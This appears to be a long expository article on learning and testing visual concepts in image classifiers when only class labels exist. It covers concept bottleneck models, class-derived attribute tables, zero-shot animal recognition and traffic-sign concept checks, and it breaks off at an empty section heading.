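# Learning and testing visual concepts in image classifiers when only class labels are available

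## Concepts, class labels and the annotations that are missing

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from example pictures, each labelled with a single category name, such as "stop sign" or "cardinal". A network can become very accurate from those names alone, yet its internal calculation consists of long strings of unnamed numbers. Research on concept-based explanation tries to connect those numbers to properties people have words for, such as a colour, a shape or a body part, but the training data seldom record these properties.

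The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, described in *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), holds more than 50,000 small photographs sorted into 43 kinds of sign. The label for a photograph of a stop sign would be the equivalent of "stop". A person explaining why it is a stop sign would add that it is red and octagonal and bears the word STOP. The formal vocabulary for road signs in *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) covers the same kinds of properties: the shape of the plate, its colours, its text and its icons.

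The class label is the category that the dataset records for an image, here "stop", and it is often the only annotation. A concept is a visual property that people can name and that several images may share, such as "red border" or "octagonal". Researchers do not fully agree on how to define a concept. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) quotes one definition that requires a concept to also matter to the model's decision, and adopts a looser one that includes any notion natural language can describe. The looser definition is more useful for asking whether a network has learned a concept at all, since the stricter one presupposes part of the answer.

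Concept labels come in two kinds. Someone, or some model, can inspect a particular photograph and write down which concepts it shows; the result is a per-image concept label. The alternative is to write down once, for each class, which concepts its members have. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, state such knowledge as logical rules: a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is octagonal, red and marked with the stop symbol. Four of their rules, rewritten as a class-concept table with one row per class and one column per concept, look like this (1 means present, and "red" and "white with red border" count as separate colour schemes):

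| Class | Red | White with red border | Octagonal | Circular | Inverted triangle | STOP | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed limit 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Speed limit 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give way | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A derived concept label comes from looking up an image's class in such a table. Every photograph of a stop sign therefore gets the labels in the first row, including one where snow covers the lettering. A per-image label for the snowy photograph would mark STOP as absent.

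With 20 concepts, labelling 50,000 photographs one by one takes a million judgements, while filling in a table for 43 classes takes 860. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) identifies the human effort of annotation as the main obstacle to scaling up methods that need concept labels. But a table works only when every image in a class shows the same concepts. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with playing cards. If the class is "Two of Hearts", every image shows a two and shows hearts, so one row describes them all. If the class is a poker hand such as "three of a kind", many different sets of cards belong to it, so no single row can list the cards in every image.

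### Putting the concepts inside the classifier

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts concepts and then predicts the class from the concept scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes this design as x → c → y. A function g, the concept predictor, turns the image x into a list c of k concept scores, and a function f turns those scores into the class y, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Most of g is usually a backbone, the pretrained or shared network that turns an image into the numerical features the other parts use.

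Training fits g to the concept labels and f to the class labels. Koh and colleagues distinguish independent training, where f learns from the true concept labels, from sequential training, where g is trained first and f learns from its scores. Joint training fits g and f together to minimise the class error plus λ times the summed concept errors, so the class labels also affect the concept scores.

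The design appeals to people who want to check or correct a model. If a radiologist sees that a high score for "bone spur" comes from a flaw in the X-ray, she can overwrite the score, and f will recompute the diagnosis. However, all three training schemes require concept labels for the training images, and the correction only makes sense if the score actually represents bone spurs.

### What it can mean to have learned a concept

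When people say that a network "has learned" the concept octagonal, they may mean that it contains information about the octagonal outline, that it uses that information to choose the class, or that its score for "octagonal" depends on the part of the picture where the outline is. Showing that one of these claims is true does not establish the others, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

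The easiest check is whether the network's features contain information about the concept. A researcher fits a linear probe to the features from one layer, a simple model that uses a weighted sum of them to predict whether the concept is present. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, something in that layer varies with the concept. As *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out, this does not show that the network relies on the concept for its predictions. A sign classifier could encode a sign's outline in its layers and still predict "stop" because of the lettering.

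Finding out whether a classifier uses a concept requires changing something and observing the class prediction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) frames this as a causal question about how the prediction responds when the presence of the concept varies. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) argues that a part of a network may also influence the output even when a probe recovers little from it. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a component has no effect on the output.

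In a concept bottleneck model, f receives only the concept scores. This guarantees that f bases the class prediction on those scores, but not that the scores are grounded. A concept score is grounded if it depends on the part of the image showing that concept. If g computes "octagonal" from the white letters in the middle of the sign, for example, the class depends on the "octagonal" score but not on the sign's outline. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this failure from another, in which the class prediction uses information that the named concepts do not express. Such information can bypass the scores, or it can be in the scores themselves as leakage, which is class information beyond what the concept names convey.

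Conversely, concept scores can be flawless and well grounded but have no effect on the class. Koh and colleagues consider a network with two separate outputs, one for concepts and one for the class, both computed from the same image. Overwriting the concept scores doesn't change the class, because the class output never receives them.

Grounding matters most when someone acts on a score. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of a bird model whose score for "curved beak" actually depends on cues to the species elsewhere in the picture. During training, f learns to use that score as evidence of the species. If a person then examines the beak and corrects the score, the new value no longer means what the score meant during training, and no one can tell how the correction will affect the prediction.

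### Working without per-image concept labels

The approach that takes the least work is to derive the concept labels from the class. Someone fills in the class-concept table from a rulebook, from expert knowledge or, as Koh and colleagues did for birds, by a majority vote over noisy per-image labels. Ordinary supervised training follows, with no change to the model. However, the concept labels no longer vary within a class. Every image labelled "stop" has the label 1 for "octagonal", so the labels don't determine whether g relies on the corners, the letters or the overall look of the sign.

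Other models can also produce the concept labels. A large language model, a system trained on text, can generate phrases describing what a cardinal or a stop sign looks like, and a vision-language model can then score how well each phrase fits each picture. Vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known, place images and texts in one space, where their similarity can serve as the score. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) defines the score for concept j as the inner product of two lists of numbers, one computed from the image and one from the phrase. The score differs from photograph to photograph, as a per-image label should, and nobody has to annotate anything.

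Kazmierczak and colleagues describe CLIP's concept scores as unfaithful because CLIP entangles related concepts. For example, the score for "tail" can be high for a picture that shows only a cat's face. Furby and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a bird is given the concept "long tail with white stripes" although its tail is out of view. In both cases the machine-written label reflects what is typical of the animal rather than what the picture shows. A class-concept table has the same weakness.

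Someone who already has a trained classifier may prefer to test it without changing it. Dankworth and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed, collect a small set of images labelled for one concept, and fit a linear classifier for that concept to the features of a hidden layer. The large training dataset needs no concept labels, and the concepts can be chosen after training, which is useful because the people who train a network do not always know which properties someone will later want to check. The method directly tests only whether the features contain information about the concept. Further tests are needed to establish whether the network uses that information and whether it is grounded, and the results depend a good deal on which images are in the small set.

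The remaining option is to name no concepts in advance. An algorithm can search a trained network's features for recurring patterns, for instance by clustering them, or a new model can form its own intermediate units while it learns the classes. Someone then names each pattern after looking at the images that activate it. Lee and colleagues note that this naming still takes manual work and that some patterns may be hard to interpret. A pattern that appears on every stop sign could be "octagonal", "red", "STOP", or some mixture with no word for it. Sinha and Zhang rate such methods as easy to scale and low in trust, which seems fair as long as the names depend on an observer's impression of a few images.

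### The limits of test accuracy

The usual way to test a classifier is to hold back some images during training and count how many the trained model gets right. The same procedure can measure concept accuracy, the share of concept labels the model predicts correctly on those images. Koh and colleagues took high concept accuracy as a sign that the predicted concepts align with the true ones, but noted in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can still score well if the validation set is skewed.

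Derived labels have this skew by construction. If T is the class-concept table and T(y, j) is its entry for class y and concept j, then the test label for concept j on an image of class y is T(y, j), whatever the photograph shows. A model can recognise the class and output the corresponding row of T without any evidence for the separate concepts. This is the lookup solution. It gets every concept right whenever it gets the class right, so its concept accuracy can never fall below its class accuracy. It can still get most concepts right when it gets the class wrong. In the table above, a model that confuses a 30 limit with a 50 limit gets six of the eight concepts right.

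High accuracy on held-back images does not show whether a model examines corners, colours and letters separately or performs the lookup. Holding back images guards against a model that has memorised individual photographs, but the link between class and concepts is the same in the held-back photographs as in the rest, so both kinds of model can produce identical scores on the whole test set.

Derived test labels can make the wrong model look better. On the stop sign with snow over its lettering, a concept predictor that responds only to visible evidence will give STOP a low score, which the test will count as an error, while the lookup will be marked correct. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy close to 100 per cent on class-derived labels can be a warning sign when the classes contain many images in which the concept is out of view.

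Per-image labels on the test images remove this fault, but others can remain when two concepts always occur together. Dankworth and colleagues observe that in realistic traffic-sign images only stop signs are octagonal and only stop signs have STOP printed on them, so no collection of such images can separate the two concepts, however carefully it is labelled. They therefore make unrealistic images, such as a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. A score for "octagonal" should be low on that sign, but it will be high if it actually tracks the lettering.

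## Animals: one attribute table per class, tested on classes never seen

A conventional classifier can recognise only the categories it was trained on, and collecting labelled photographs of every kind of animal is slow. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) tried to recognise animals for which the classifier had no training pictures. Someone who has never seen a giant panda, but has read that it is a large, furry, black-and-white animal, could probably pick one out at a zoo. To let a classifier do the same, they described each animal by its attributes, their word for concepts.

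They built the Animals with Attributes dataset for this purpose. Its download page at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), lists 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 numeric attribute values for each kind. The values come from a table that the cognitive scientist Daniel Osherson and his colleagues published in 1991, long before anyone collected the images.

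Kazmierczak and colleagues count this work among the predecessors of the concept bottleneck model. They also write that the early attribute methods needed concept labels for each image, but here every concept label comes from the animal's class.

Some of the attributes are not visual. Gao's (2016) course slides on *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* include life habits and geography alongside shape and colour, with "eats bamboo" as an example. A photograph of a panda asleep on a rock doesn't show what it eats, so a predictor for "eats bamboo" that succeeds on that photograph must be using a proxy, such as the panda's markings. Attributes like this one can't be grounded even in principle, because no part of the picture shows them.

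### Direct attribute prediction

The paper's main method, direct attribute prediction, trains on images from forty animal classes and is tested on the other ten. Each training image gets its class's row of the attribute table, with the numeric values converted to yes-or-no labels using a threshold. A separate predictor for each attribute learns to output the probability that an image has that attribute.

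No predictor has seen a giant panda, but the table has a row for it. Given a new image x, the method compares the predicted attributes with the row of each unseen class z. If T(z, j) is the table's entry for class z and attribute j, and aⱼ is the value of attribute j in the image, the score is

score(z) = ∏ⱼ p(aⱼ = T(z, j) | x) / p(aⱼ = T(z, j))

∏ⱼ means multiplying over all the attributes. The top of the fraction is the predicted probability that the image agrees with the row on attribute j. If the row has a 0 there, this is the probability that the attribute is absent. The bottom is how common the row's value for that attribute is among the training classes. The method predicts the unseen class with the highest score.

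The formula follows from Bayes' rule if we assume that every member of a class has exactly the attributes in its row, that all the unseen classes are equally likely beforehand, and that the attributes can be treated independently. The last assumption is doubtful for animals. If two attributes nearly always occur together, and their predictors respond to the same thing in the picture, the product counts that evidence twice.

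Suppose the unseen animals are a leopard and a moose, and the photograph shows a leopard half hidden by grass. With invented numbers for three attributes, the inputs might be:

| Attribute | Share of training animals with it | Predicted probability for the photograph | Leopard | Moose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Spotted | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hooved | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

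Multiplying the probabilities without the correction gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.144 for the leopard and 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224 for the moose, so the moose scores higher. With the correction, the leopard scores (0.8/0.75) × (0.3/0.1) × (0.6/0.7) ≈ 2.74 and the moose (0.8/0.75) × (0.7/0.9) × (0.4/0.3) ≈ 1.11. The 0.3 probability for "spotted" now counts as evidence for the leopard because it is three times the share of spotted animals in training.

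Gao reports that direct attribute prediction was 40.5 per cent accurate on the ten unseen animals, where guessing would get 10 per cent. An ordinary classifier, which needs labelled pictures of the animals it has to name, reached 65.9 per cent. These results date from 2009 and used hand-designed image features, so the absolute numbers matter less today than the testing method.

### Why holding out whole animals is harder

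*Describing Objects by Their Attributes* (Farhadi et al., 2009) identifies the new difficulty in learning attributes as generalising across categories, not just across instances within a category. A model that uses the lookup solution memorises which attributes accompany each of the 40 training animals. This works when the test contains only new images of those animals, but the model has no row for an unseen animal such as the giant panda, whose combination of attributes may match none of the 40 rows.

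Lampert and colleagues' second method, indirect attribute prediction, trains an ordinary classifier on the 40 known animals. For a new image x, the classifier gives a probability p(k | x) for each known animal k. The method then computes the probability of attribute j as Σₖ T(k, j) · p(k | x), a weighted average of the known animals' table entries. If the classifier gives one animal 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, the predicted attributes are a 60–40 mixture of theirs. This is a soft version of the lookup solution, and no part of it learns any attribute separately. Gao puts its accuracy at 27.8 per cent, well below the direct method but nearly three times chance.

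The gap is smaller in later results. ISTA (2017) published a successor dataset, usually called AwA2, with 37,322 new images of the same 50 animals, and scored a range of methods on both datasets. One of them, CONSE, also starts by classifying an image among the known animals and then averages their descriptions. On the recommended split of classes, CONSE scored 45.6 per cent on the original dataset and 44.5 on the successor, against 44.1 and 46.1 for direct attribute prediction. Since a method built on recognising classes did about as well as one that trains a predictor for each attribute, a score in this range on unseen animals is weak evidence that a model detects each attribute separately. Direct attribute prediction may also rely on similarity to known animals, because a predictor for "spotted" can learn to respond to anything that resembles a spotted training animal.

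The test also depends on the model never having seen the test classes. By 2017 most methods used a backbone trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose categories include some of the test animals. ISTA warns about this overlap and asks people who use such features to use a different split. Direct attribute prediction fell from 57.1 per cent on the old split to 44.1 on the recommended one for the original dataset, and from 58.7 to 46.1 for the successor. SAE, which had the highest scores on the old split, at 80.6 and 80.7 per cent, dropped to 53.0 and 54.1. The two splits have different test animals, so some of the drop may come from harder animals rather than the overlap. Still, such a large change in the ranking suggests that some scores on the old split were high partly because the backbones had already been trained on the test animals.

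Even with a clean split, proxies can carry over from the training animals to their relatives. In the original split, the walrus and the dolphin are training animals and the seal is a test animal. A predictor that detects a blue, wavy background will do well on "lives in water" for all three without using the animal itself. Tigers and leopards share a cat-like appearance that could stand in for many separate attributes. Holding out classes exposes a proxy only if some held-out animals have the proxy without the attribute, or the attribute without the proxy, and this may not be true of animals with close relatives in the training set.

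Class accuracy is also a poor measure of how well any single attribute is predicted. Four well-chosen yes-or-no attributes allow sixteen combinations, enough in principle to tell ten animals apart, so the product could still pick the right animal if most of the 85 predictors were poor. Gao's slides therefore also show how well each predictor ranks the test images, measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute scores higher than one without it. A random predictor has an AUC of 0.5. AUC is more informative about individual attributes, but the correct answers still come from the table, regardless of what each photograph shows.

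### Making attribute predictors compete for features

Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, tried to keep attribute predictors from learning proxies during training. They argue that predictors tend to learn properties that merely correlate with the intended one in the training images. In a talk on this work, *Learning the right thing with visual attributes*, Grauman uses the attributes "brown" and "forest animal" as an example. If most brown animals in the training set live in forests, a learner can't tell which of the two attributes a label refers to, and both predictors may use the same mixture of brown fur and trees.

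Their method trains all the predictors together. Someone first sorts the attributes into groups by meaning, such as colours and habitats. A penalty added to the training error then encourages predictors in the same group to rely on the same image features, and discourages predictors in different groups from doing so. If the predictor for "brown" already relies heavily on a feature that measures fur colour, the penalty pushes the predictor for "forest animal" towards other features, perhaps ones that respond to the trees. Decorrelating attributes is therefore different from grounding them in the animal's body, since the background may be the right evidence for a habitat.

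Jayaraman and colleagues tested the method on three datasets and report that their attribute detectors generalise much better to unseen categories than earlier approaches. Unseen categories are a good test of the claim because correlations in the training animals are less likely to hold in new ones. However, the grouping comes from outside the images, and the penalty only encourages unrelated attributes to use different features. If two attributes always occur together, it can't determine which feature belongs to which attribute. Experiments with rendered shapes, where researchers can control which concepts co-occur, examine that case directly.

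In *Divide, Share, and Conquer*, an extended account of this approach, Chen, Jayaraman and colleagues argue that indiscriminate sharing of features causes a second problem besides the confusion between correlated attributes. An attribute can look very different from one class to another. A dolphin's tail and a fox's tail have little in common visually, and a single predictor for both may learn something vague that fits each loosely. This creates a trade-off for anyone relying on held-out classes, because requiring a predictor to work on every animal can make it less precise.

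Kazmierczak and colleagues do the opposite with CLIP's entangled concept scores, training a layer that merges related concepts, such as "hair", "muzzle" and "tail", into a few combined units. This gives up separate scores for the three concepts, but if those scores were never reliable, it also avoids presenting them as if they were.

### The animal table in a 2026 model

In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) use the animal table to decide which part of a network should learn each attribute. They train earlier layers on attributes that many classes share and later layers on more specific ones, whereas concept bottleneck models usually predict all their concepts at a single layer near the end.

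They get the order from formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory of tables of objects and properties. A formal concept pairs a set of classes with a set of attributes. The classes are all those that have every attribute in the set, and the attributes are all those that every class in the set has. In their example, dogs, cats and tigers are all animals and vertebrates, which makes one pair. Cats and tigers are also feline, which makes a more specific pair with fewer classes and more attributes. Arranging all such pairs from general to specific produces a lattice.

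To match levels of the lattice to parts of the network, Vemuri and colleagues cluster the images by their features after each block of layers, with as many clusters as classes. They then compute the average number of classes per cluster. Blocks whose clusters mix many classes are assigned a general level of the lattice, and blocks whose clusters separate the classes are assigned a specific one. At each chosen block, the network learns to predict the attributes at that level and the group of classes that still fit. The class scores from one level scale those of the next, so a class ruled out at an early level seldom becomes a candidate again.

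All of these training signals come from the class label, including the group, which is the set of classes that share a formal concept with the image's class at that level. The lattice therefore gives the network the label's information in a more structured form, but adds nothing about what a particular photograph shows.

The datasets are AwA2, ImageNet100 and CIFAR100, the last two with 100 classes each. Experts supplied the attribute table for AwA2, and a large language model wrote the other two. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over three training runs. They include results for a second version of the model, in which GPT-4 built the hierarchy, and results from when Vemuri and colleagues switched off a random 1 per cent of the attributes.

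| Dataset | Standard bottleneck | Lattice model | Lattice, 1% off | GPT-4 hierarchy | GPT-4 hierarchy, 1% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 90.36 | 92.13 | 91.51 | 92.67 | 92.30 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.27 | 91.88 | 60.57 | 91.47 | 89.20 |
| CIFAR100 | 76.63 | 79.47 | 51.06 | 80.35 | 76.16 |

The lattice model beats the standard bottleneck on all three datasets, though it isn't always the most accurate model in the comparison. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, reached 93.11 per cent on AwA2. The lattice model's features form cleaner clusters of classes than those of any other method tested.

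The 92.13 per cent on AwA2 is not comparable with the 40.5 per cent from 2009. The newer figure is for new photographs of animal classes the network had trained on, so the network could achieve it by recognising the class and looking up its attributes. Clean clusters of classes are not evidence against this, since recognising the class early would also produce them.

Vemuri and colleagues test for leakage by removing attributes. They reason that if accuracy barely changes, the class information must be reaching the output some other way. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR100, the lattice model loses around 30 points and the GPT-4 version only a few, which they take as an advantage of the lattice. On AwA2, the one dataset with an expert table, both versions lose less than a point, so by the same reasoning the lattice model leaks there too. The drop may instead be small because only about one of the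 85 attributes (1 per cent) was removed, and the others were enough to identify the animal. A large drop is also hard to interpret, because it shows that the class prediction depends on the missing scores but not that those scores are grounded.

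## Traffic signs: colour, shape and symbol labels derived from the class

The table for traffic signs lists only visible properties, whereas the animal table included some that a photograph can't show, such as "smelly". Regulations fix each sign's colours, shape and symbols, so the table is correct for nearly every photograph in a class, except where the sign is damaged, covered or blurred. Class-derived labels should therefore work at least as well for traffic signs as for any other kind of image.

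The German benchmark began as a competition in automatic sign recognition, which Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, set up with 43 classes and no concept labels. The labels came later, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, defined 43 concepts, a number that matches the number of classes by coincidence, and assigned them to the classes. Heidemann and colleagues list them in five groups:

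- main colour: white, red, blue, yellow
- border colour: white, red
- shape: round, triangular, square, octagonal
- number: the digits 0 to 3 and 5 to 8 (no speed limit in the benchmark contains a 4 or a 9)
- symbol: 25 entries, including a car, a truck, the word STOP, a construction site, diagonal stripes and six kinds of arrow

The following excerpt shows ten of these concepts for seven of the classes. Yield is the sign called "give way" in Britain, and the 80 sign is the one that ends an 80 km/h limit.

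| Class | White | Red | Yellow | Red border | Round | Triangular | Square | Octagonal | STOP | Construction site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No entry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
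| No vehicles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 80 limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every photograph of class y gets the same derived labels, c = T[y], where T[y] is the row for that class. This limits in two ways what a classifier can learn from the labels and what we can test with them.

### Concepts with identical columns

The "octagonal" and "STOP" columns are identical in both the excerpt and the full table, because only the stop sign is octagonal or has that word on it. The "yellow" and "square" columns are also identical in both, because only the priority road sign is yellow or square.

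The "octagonal" and "STOP" columns of the table are identical, so nothing in the training labels ties one output to the outline and the other to the lettering. Swapping a trained model's two outputs also leaves the number of correct answers on class-derived test labels unchanged. Both outputs could respond to the lettering, or to the combination of red and white, and more photographs of the same 43 classes wouldn't help.

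The argument also applies to columns where one concept is present exactly when the other is absent. *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability* (Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson, 2022) gives an example with four signs from the benchmark, two with red and two with parallel tilted lines. A red detector with its output reversed could serve as a detector for the lines.

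Class labels alone can't distinguish two concepts that always occur together. Such concepts can be separated by using pictures that contain one without the other, such as the impossible signs that Dankworth and colleagues generated, or by restricting which features each output may use. Concepts that nearly always occur together are also hard to examine. Heidemann and colleagues wanted to compare each concept's accuracy on photographs where a second concept agrees with it and where it doesn't, but the benchmark had the necessary photographs for only 18 of the 903 possible pairs.

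### How well a lookup solution can score

Take a model that uses the lookup solution. Let a be its class accuracy and K the number of concepts. For the images it misclassifies, let d be the average number of entries in which the true row and the predicted row differ. An image with the right class has all K concepts right, and an image with the wrong class has K − d right on average. So

concept accuracy = a + (1 − a)(1 − d/K)

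The second term can't be negative, so concept accuracy is at least a. The same holds for each concept taken alone, since a correct class always gives the correct entry.

In practice the second term is large, because models tend to confuse similar signs. In the excerpt, even a model that mistakes Priority road for Stop, two signs with little in common, gets five of the ten concepts right. With all 43 concepts, a class accuracy of 99 per cent and an average of four wrong entries per mistake, the lookup solution reaches a concept accuracy of 99.9 per cent. A concept accuracy that high on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned 43 separate properties.

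### Predicting class and attributes in one network

The Fraunhofer concepts extend an earlier list by Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020). In *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, they trained networks to output a sign's class and its attributes, then used the attributes to check the class.

The features in their network become more complex with each layer, so they predicted colours from the features after the second layer, shapes after the third, and numbers and symbols after the fourth. This restriction can help with identical columns, because the shape output is predicted from simpler features than the symbol output. It isn't guaranteed to help, because features at the third layer might already pick up the lettering.

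About 39 per cent of the data are synthetic signs that recombine colours, shapes and symbols from the original pictures. Some are square but not yellow, for instance, so that "square" can be told apart from "yellow". Their labels come from how each image was made, so they are correct for that image, whereas labels derived from the class may not be.

Kronenberger and Haselhoff wanted to know how the class and the attributes should depend on each other. For an image x, a class y and a list of attributes z, the joint probability can be split in two ways:

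p(y, z | x) = p(y | x) · p(z | y, x)

p(y, z | x) = p(z | x) · p(y | z, x)

Both factorizations are exact, but they lead to different networks. If the class y comes first, the attribute outputs receive the predicted class as an input. If the attributes z come first, the class output receives the predicted attributes. It also receives image features, so the network isn't a concept bottleneck. In either version, the attributes can also depend on one another. The simplest design drops all of these dependencies and uses shared features to predict y and each attribute in z separately.

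Their check, the reject option, works with conditions that connect attributes to classes. A necessary attribute must be present if the class is correct, and a sufficient one implies the class by itself. From the predicted attributes, the check collects every class whose conditions are met. It accepts the network's prediction only if the collection contains that class and no other. Kronenberger and Haselhoff work through three cases:

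- The network predicts an 80 limit, and the attributes are round, red and white, 8 and 0. Only the 80 limit fits, so the check accepts.
- The network predicts an 80 limit, but the 8 is missing from the attributes. No class fits, so the check rejects.
- The network predicts a bicycle sign, and the attributes include both "bicycle" and "uneven". Two classes fit, so the check rejects.

The table gives their results in per cent. The last column, calculated from the others, compares the errors among all images with those left among the accepted ones.

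| Design | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Class accuracy, accepted images | Images rejected | Share of class errors rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no attributes | 92.20 | – | – | – | – |
| Class and attributes separate | 92.34 | 84.95 | 98.14 | 15.05 | 79 |
| Attributes depend on class | 90.75 | 87.36 | 95.33 | 12.64 | 56 |
| Attributes depend on class and each other | 92.03 | 89.85 | 95.29 | 10.15 | 47 |
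| Class depends on attributes | 98.04 | 88.28 | 99.35 | 11.72 | 71 |
| Class depends on attributes, attributes on each other | 97.86 | 89.78 | 99.27 | 10.22 | 69 |

The rise from 92.20 to 98.04 per cent is not strong evidence that attributes help a classifier, because the networks differ greatly in size. The reference network has about 290,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, while the others have 4.6 to 4.8 million, roughly sixteen times as many. Kronenberger and Haselhoff note that the extra parameters may be a reason for the gain. The design with separate outputs is about as large and gained almost nothing, but this doesn't rule out network size as the cause, because its extra parameters are used for the attributes and don't feed the class output. A fair control would feed extra branches of the same size into the class output without giving them attribute labels.

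The highest attribute score, 89.85 per cent, is easy to misread because it belongs to a design in which the attribute outputs receive the predicted class. On a real photograph the class determines every attribute, so those outputs could score well without using the image. The last column suggests that something like this happened. Designs whose attributes depend on the class rejected about half of their class errors, while the design with separate outputs rejected 79 per cent. When the predicted class is wrong, attributes that depend on it will tend to agree with it, which makes the error harder to detect. If the outputs only looked up the attributes of the predicted class, the check would never reject anything.

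By the same reasoning, an attribute accuracy *below* the class accuracy can be informative. The most accurate design named the class correctly 98.04 per cent of the time, so deriving the attributes from its predicted class would have been at least that accurate on real photographs. Its attribute accuracy was only 88.28 per cent, so the attributes evidently weren't just derived from the predicted class, though that doesn't establish that the network used the right part of the image to predict them. Separate scores for the synthetic signs would have been a better test, but Kronenberger and Haselhoff don't give them.

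The check also rejects more correct predictions than errors. For every 10,000 images, the most accurate design makes 196 class errors. The check rejects about 139 of these, along with about 1,030 correct predictions. This may be acceptable for a driver-assistance system that can wait for the next video frame.

Karimi and colleagues use a stricter check, which reports an error whenever the predicted concepts differ at all from the predicted class's row. They also work out which concepts are worth predicting. A concept can reveal a confusion between two classes only if one class has it and the other doesn't. If it belongs to G of the N classes, it can reveal a share 2G(N − G) / (N(N − 1)) of all possible confusions, which is largest when about half the classes have the concept. "STOP" belongs to only one of the 43 classes, so it can reveal under 5 per cent of them. Adding "octagonal" reveals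 no more confusions, because it belongs to the same single class.

They tested the check on adversarial images, which an algorithm has altered slightly so that the classifier makes mistakes. Under the strongest alteration, the classifier misclassified 88 of every 100 images. The concept check caught 72 of those 88, a comparison of two separately trained classifiers caught 77, and both methods together caught 86. Their measure ignores false alarms, so a check that flagged every image would have caught all 88.

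### One network for each concept

Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (*Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, 2024) split the concept predictor into separately trained networks, one per concept, to make maintenance easier. If the network for one symbol performs badly, engineers can retrain it without changing the others. This matters because every change to a safety-related system needs new evidence.

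They compared three methods for turning the concept scores into a class: a decision tree, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and nearest-centroid classification. Nearest-centroid classification needs no training. It treats each row of the class-concept table as a point and chooses the class whose point is closest to the predicted scores. It was the most accurate, at 97.66 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 96.01 per cent when they first rounded the scores to 0 or 1. An unrounded score of 0.4 for a faint symbol can still help select the correct class, although unrounded scores can also allow more leakage.

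The networks' average concept accuracy was 97.551 per cent. This balanced accuracy gives images with the concept the same total weight as images without it, so a network can't score well on a rare symbol by always predicting "absent". The lowest score was 83.333 per cent, for an arrow pointing to the bottom left, and the highest was 99.996 per cent, for "STOP".

Even that highest score doesn't show which concept a network has learned, because the networks for "STOP" and "octagonal" train on the same photographs with the same labels. If their settings are also the same, they differ only in the random numbers that training starts from. Separate networks prevent one concept's output from using features learned for another, but both networks can still learn the same cue independently.

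The modular design makes it easy to add data from elsewhere, because a network for one concept only needs images labelled for that concept, while an ordinary classifier needs images that fit its list of classes. Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues chose four weak symbol networks and added African, Arabic and Belgian signs where those datasets contained the symbol. The figures are averages over ten training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

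| Symbol | German signs only | With other countries' signs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 91.05 ± 1.67 | 95.52 ± 1.17 |
| Arrow to the bottom left | 84.45 ± 3.15 | 89.17 ± 5.82 |
| Curve to the left | 93.73 ± 10.43 | 96.75 ± 7.06 |
| Roundabout arrow | 95.67 ± 2.76 | 97.58 ± 1.22 |

All four averages rose, but only the gain for "attention" is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The German test set has 60 to 90 positive images for each of the other three concepts. Class accuracy rose from 97.66 to 97.83 per cent. Foreign signs could in principle also separate concepts that always occur together, but only if the other country combines them differently, and stop signs are octagonal in most of the world.

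### Yield and the distance between classes

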